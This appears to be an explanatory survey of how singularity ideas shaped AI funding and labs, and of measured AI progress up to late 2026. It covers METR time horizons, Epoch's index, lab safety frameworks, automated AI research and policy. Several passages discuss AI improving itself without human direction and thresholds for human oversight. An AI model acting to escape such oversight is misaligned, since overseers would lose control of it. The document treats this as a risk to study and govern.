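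One funder's involvement can be traced to Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring Into the Singularity". Mara Hvistendahl reported in *The Guardian* in 2019 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across it in 2007. He later met Yudkowsky, gave money to his institute, helped to found two organisations that study risks to humanity's survival, and invested in DeepMind and then Anthropic. The essay contained the halving argument, which Yudkowsky no longer accepted by the time Tallinn read it.

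Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's co-founders, both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that they used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who had founded the Summit with Kurzweil, and that Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took general AI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, though by then Yudkowsky wanted the opposite.

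Altman took part in one of these decisions and knew the people involved in the other, so his remark is strong evidence, though it was a short, partly teasing post. Neither he nor Metz shows that the companies would not have existed otherwise. Hassabis and Legg already meant to build general AI when they went to the Summit. They found an investor there, perhaps a year or two earlier than they would have elsewhere.

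The safety organisations had little money at first. In August 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). By Karnofsky's figures, Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI at more than $14.7 million by July 2022. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser had brought MIRI closer to effective altruism while he ran it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and choose careers.

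### What people came to believe

It is harder to show why anybody changed their mind, but Legg, the founder of a leading laboratory, has traced his forecast to a book from the 1990s. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. By about 2001 he had settled on an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Kurzweil influenced him through this projection of exponential growth.

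Karnofsky's case is mixed evidence of the advocates' influence. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* records that he later reversed his view of AI risk and of many of the ideas and people of effective altruism, changes he describes as interrelated. New friends had brought him the arguments, but his 2016 post also cites evidence that did not exist when he wrote his criticism. Between 2010 and 2015 the error rate of the best image-recognition programs fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

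AI researchers also had goals that did not come from the Extropians, and they could see for themselves that achieving those goals would matter. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, already assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In their standard 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded.

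Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest case of someone who came to worry about AI for reasons other than the 1990s writers' arguments. He helped develop the methods behind deep learning and had no part in the singularity movement. When he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he said that he used to think machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, and that he no longer did. He said what language models could do had changed his mind. His case is some evidence against the 1990s writers' influence, but by then Bostrom and others had spent a decade making the worry respectable, and nobody can say how much easier that made it for Hinton to speak or for newspapers to take him seriously.

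### The critical histories

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres, gives the most ambitious account of the influence. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of perfected future generations, a vision they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that both the people racing to build general AI and the people warning against it come from this background, and that the warnings make the product sound powerful and draw attention away from the workers, artists and minorities whom existing systems already harm. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose,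 but nobody can write a complete safety test for a machine meant to do everything.

Records of people and money support much of Gebru and Torres's argument. Altman credits Yudkowsky with helping to start the AI race, and Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible until about 2001. In 2023, when Gebru and Torres were already presenting the argument in public, James Hughes, who had criticised the Extropians from the left, and Eli Sennesh replied that it resembled a conspiracy theory because it turned a quarrelsome set of philosophies, some of them left-wing, into a single plot. Hanson and Yudkowsky belonged to the same small circle but disagreed about its central claim for over a decade. The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. Nor does a shared background explain Hinton's views, or the companies that invested in AI because it had begun to make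 money.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker attacks the content of the forecasts. He argues that technology billionaires have adopted futures from science fiction that physics and biology don't support, and that the promise of salvation through technology excuses their pursuit of endless growth. He also points out that exponential trends always end. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil, whose double exponential has already failed. It is much weaker against Chalmers, who rejected the hardware curve, and against Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, where the result depends on the returns to reinvestment. Becker's question of who profits from a belief is still worth asking, since a company may find it easier to raise money if it says it is about to build a superintelligence.

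Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They found that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. The same network recruits newcomers, teaches them what to worry about and rewards work on those worries. Karnofsky gave an example from inside the community when he wrote in his post that his three advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and that they were not a representative sample. Two of them, Amodei and Olah, co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

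The community trains its own members and awards its own prizes. This makes its members' agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since other sciences do the same. If ten forecasters reach similar dates after reading the same authors and talking to the same friends, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if ten strangers had reached those dates separately.

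## Measured trends and claimed thresholds in AI since 2020

Much of the forecasting in the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied now starts from two measures that didn't exist when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*: the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and a score that combines many tests. Both have risen steadily for years. The organisations that publish or use these measures now often claim thresholds too, meaning levels of ability at which they expect the pace of progress or the danger to change.

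### The length of the tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known curve. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the "50% time horizon", which is the time people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The procedure, as described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, has three steps:

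1. People with the relevant skills work through a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts every task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is three hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 45 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both the 50% and 80% horizons, and the 80% horizon matters more to anyone relying on the model's work.

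*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every four to five months. METR (2026) found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After METR's update of November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold each year and would reach a working year in about twenty months.

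These figures are less exact than they look. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, nearly four doublings, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks leave out most of the judgement real work requires because a program marks every answer.

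If realistic work were consistently ten times harder for models, the curve would be about a year too early, but its slope would be right. If models also improved more slowly on such work, the slope would be wrong too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, began to examine this in the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

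### An index with no natural unit

Epoch AI, a research group, fits a similar curve to build its Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch looks for the values that best match all the published scores at once. No model has a score on every test, but two models with no test in common can be compared through a third that shares a test with each. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

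The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. The faster rise came from a method that people developed, so a bend in the curve doesn't by itself show that machines are improving themselves.

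On 11 November 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. That trend, a rise of 14 points a year from the 136.6 of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, would have reached about 167 by the time Fable 5.2 came out, which puts the model roughly six months ahead. Six days later Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same level. Two models above the line are stronger evidence than one that the slope has changed, but they came out within weeks of each other, so the new slope can't be measured until later models are scored.

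Recent progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's time-horizon chart, although both groups test much the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither scale is the right one. Nobody has a unit of AI ability that represents the same amount of improvement at every level, as a degree Celsius does for warming. The choice of scale can even decide an old argument over Vinge's half-joking law of software, which predicts steady linear gains from exponentially growing computing power. Recent progress fits that prediction on Epoch's index but not on METR's chart.

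A sudden change of pace is easier to establish than a gradual one. If progress doubles in speed one day, the graph's slope just after that day is twice the slope just before it on any smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. Redrawing the graph on a different scale can make a gradual acceleration disappear.

### Levels in the laboratories' safety frameworks

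Since 2023 the leading AI laboratories have published frameworks that tie their precautions to levels of dangerous ability. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. The company tests its models for these abilities and promises stronger safeguards for those that have them.

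Of these levels, the ones for AI research are closest to the kind of threshold I. J. Good described. Most of the others are not of that kind, because a model that helps a novice make a weapon is dangerous but doesn't change how fast later models improve. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model as useful to each researcher as a good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer with a 2024 model. "Critical" means fully automated research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

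In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic similarly defined "dramatic acceleration" as making two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, in one year. Both companies therefore use the rate of progress to recognise the most important threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed its threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her reading of the policy in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

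OpenAI is also deliberately working towards this ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI had announced a September 2026 target for an earlier step, an "automated research intern", and says it met that target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI adds that it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely. The difference between a complete automated researcher and the "Critical" level depends mainly on how much people still direct the research.

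### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

A smooth curve is weak evidence against thresholds when it measures only what goes into a system, though smooth curves are often used to argue against them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives an example in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

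GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and the model at 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that Pachocki's colleagues had thought about for years, though the differences between those percentages don't look dramatic. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Yudkowsky agreed, in a remark that thezvi reprints in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

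The measure also misses some kinds of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason after they had learned to predict text. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

Pachocki's examples support one kind of threshold, in which an ability appears when a smoothly changing quantity reaches a certain value. Good claimed that the curve itself would change after a threshold was crossed, so smooth progress before then doesn't count against his claim. If AI did most of the research for several years and measured progress did not accelerate, that would count against it. Even then, someone would have to check that the problems had not become harder at the same rate as the researchers became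 faster.

### Whether AI research has sped up

METR tried to answer this question from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, it compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the preceding year and a half. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold increase in speed (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

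This is the best evidence so far that the feedback Good described has begun to matter. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects large effects from automated research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that one could still argue, from public models alone, that there was a single jump in April and otherwise no change of pace.

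Outsiders cannot check much of Anthropic's account. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the deletions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved most.

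The effect appears smaller in OpenAI's figures. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's public trend. Pachocki attributes the recent steep improvement in perplexity mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

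Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and even if they are right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time it took before. If the automated part took no time at all, the company would still be only 2.2 times as fast, so any further speedup would have to come from the work that AI does badly.

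### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the update of 18 November 2026, shows how uneven that work is. AI agents now complete on their own an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Completed without help |
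|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

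OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over only suitable work, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks. People came up with most of the main ideas in both of the latest models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, one researcher credited an agent with key insights, and another said an idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

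METR's horizon of about a working week means a 50% success rate on tasks of roughly 40 hours. On OpenAI's real tasks, agents fall just short of 50% at two to four hours, less than a tenth of that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is growing, because the length of OpenAI's real tasks that agents complete with 80% success has increased much more slowly since June than METR's trend would suggest. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's curve to predict dates. The curve measures success on tasks that a program can mark, so slower progress on OpenAI's tasks doesn't contradict it, and a few months is a short time over which to judge a trend.

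### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has worked out what a runaway would require. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own improvement:

- Software: AI finds better algorithms and training methods.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips.
- Chip production: AI and robots build more chip factories.

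The software loop is the fastest, because it needs no new factories and could run in existing data centres. It might therefore leave one company or country far ahead of the others. The other two loops take longer to start, but could continue after programmers had found most of the possible software improvements.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software means more or better researchers to improve the software further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and if it is below one, progress slows. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated this number at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2.

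This is the question Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed over the halving argument, now with numerical estimates. A value of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the one before, just under the factor of two at which the runaway fails. The whole range corresponds to factors between 1.2 and 5.7. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

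A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the process even if the ideas kept coming, because the stock of chips is fixed. Suppose research output depends on thinking to the power *s* and on computing to the power 1 − *s*. The number then has to exceed 1/*s* instead of one. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing to keep their agents for three months. If both losses reduce research by the same amount, *s* is about 0.41, and the number would have to exceed 2.4. The stated preferences of 101 employees are a poor measure of *s*, but they suggest that computing matters enough to decide the outcome.

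### Two essays from 2025

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as both normal and important. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. They expect the last stage to take decades, as it did when factories adopted electric motors and gained little until they had changed their buildings and working habits.

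They also argue that power matters more than intelligence, because what a system can do to the world depends on what people let it control. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They recommend a policy of resilience, preparing society to withstand many kinds of accidents and misuse instead of trying to prevent one catastrophe.

Max More had expected much the same when he predicted a surge. The argument is strongest for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly. It is harder to apply to AI laboratories, where staff adopt new models within days and the product they are improving is AI itself. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America cites, that he welcomed METR's turn to open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that the models did poorly on them.

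Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, opens by claiming that "the takeoff has started". Altman described the use of AI in AI research as a larval form of self-improvement, and expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. But he thought people would hardly notice the change, because wonders soon become routine. Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kurzweil had said nearly the same about the steep part of his curve. Altman used the language of a threshold, including an "event horizon" that humanity had already passed, to describe a trend.

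He had some reason to expect little fuss. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that when machines passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades, daily life went on. That is evidence against this particular threshold, which Kurzweil had used to date human-level AI. Good and Yudkowsky cared about the ability to design better machines, which a convincing conversation doesn't require.

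### Output and productivity

Hanson's preferred measure of a singularity in 1998 was economic output, which so far shows little sign of one. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the data-centre boom had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, but this had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because they import most of the equipment and imports don't add to domestic output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the gain was about 0.6%.

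Furman's estimates measure the effects of spending, which a railway boom could also have produced. Work done by AI should appear as higher productivity, which his simulation leaves out. He thinks productivity has begun to rise a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists are more doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and most of the firms it describes use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after an adjustment for how fully businesses use their capacity.

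The figures show that no economic singularity has happened yet, which nobody claims, but they are less useful for predicting one. In Hanson's model of machine workers, growth stays ordinary until computers can replace labour. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect weak figures at this stage, because firms take so long to reorganise. The predictions would differ once machines could do most office jobs cheaply. If growth then stayed near 2% for another decade, Hanson's model would be wrong and the theory of slow adoption would look much more plausible.

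### Vinge's dates and signs

Vinge expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a time horizon of four minutes. The means arguably existed by then, since later models use many of the same methods on more hardware, but Vinge also said that the human era would end shortly after. He gave a more careful range for the event itself, and that range has not yet ended, since it runs to 2030. AI has surpassed most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it has not brought about the break in human history that he described.

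The evidence for the signs he listed is mixed. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and it has reached programming and parts of research. He also expected true technological unemployment, but Carollo and colleagues find that labour market effects are "small and somewhat mixed". His other main sign was that ideas would spread faster, but nobody has a good measure of this.

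Vinge was more accurate about how the researchers would feel. He had imagined them surprised by a system they thought they were only adjusting, and Pachocki describes the mathematical results that arrived one after another in a company chat as "deeply surreal". Vinge also wrote in 1993 that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that the singularity was not going to happen, and that levelling-off did not occur.

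Vinge's neglected alternative, using computers to amplify human intelligence, describes the present better than a computer that wakes up. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once. However, METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI will soon play a larger part.

### Thresholds in politics

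On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that people must always keep control, and he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight. The danger he described is similar to the one Good described, and to the highest level in OpenAI's framework for self-improvement.

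Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for all the leading companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Pachocki also hoped the industry would slow down, and he wanted mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He has since proposed that developers agree on limits for perplexity and other measurements, and not pass them until they can monitor AI better. Such limits are easier to enforce than a ban on self-improvement, but developers would have to set them without knowing which abilities models would gain just past them.

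In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI. Under the order, the term Bostrom used as his title therefore also applies to simple software, such as a program that sorts an agency's mail.
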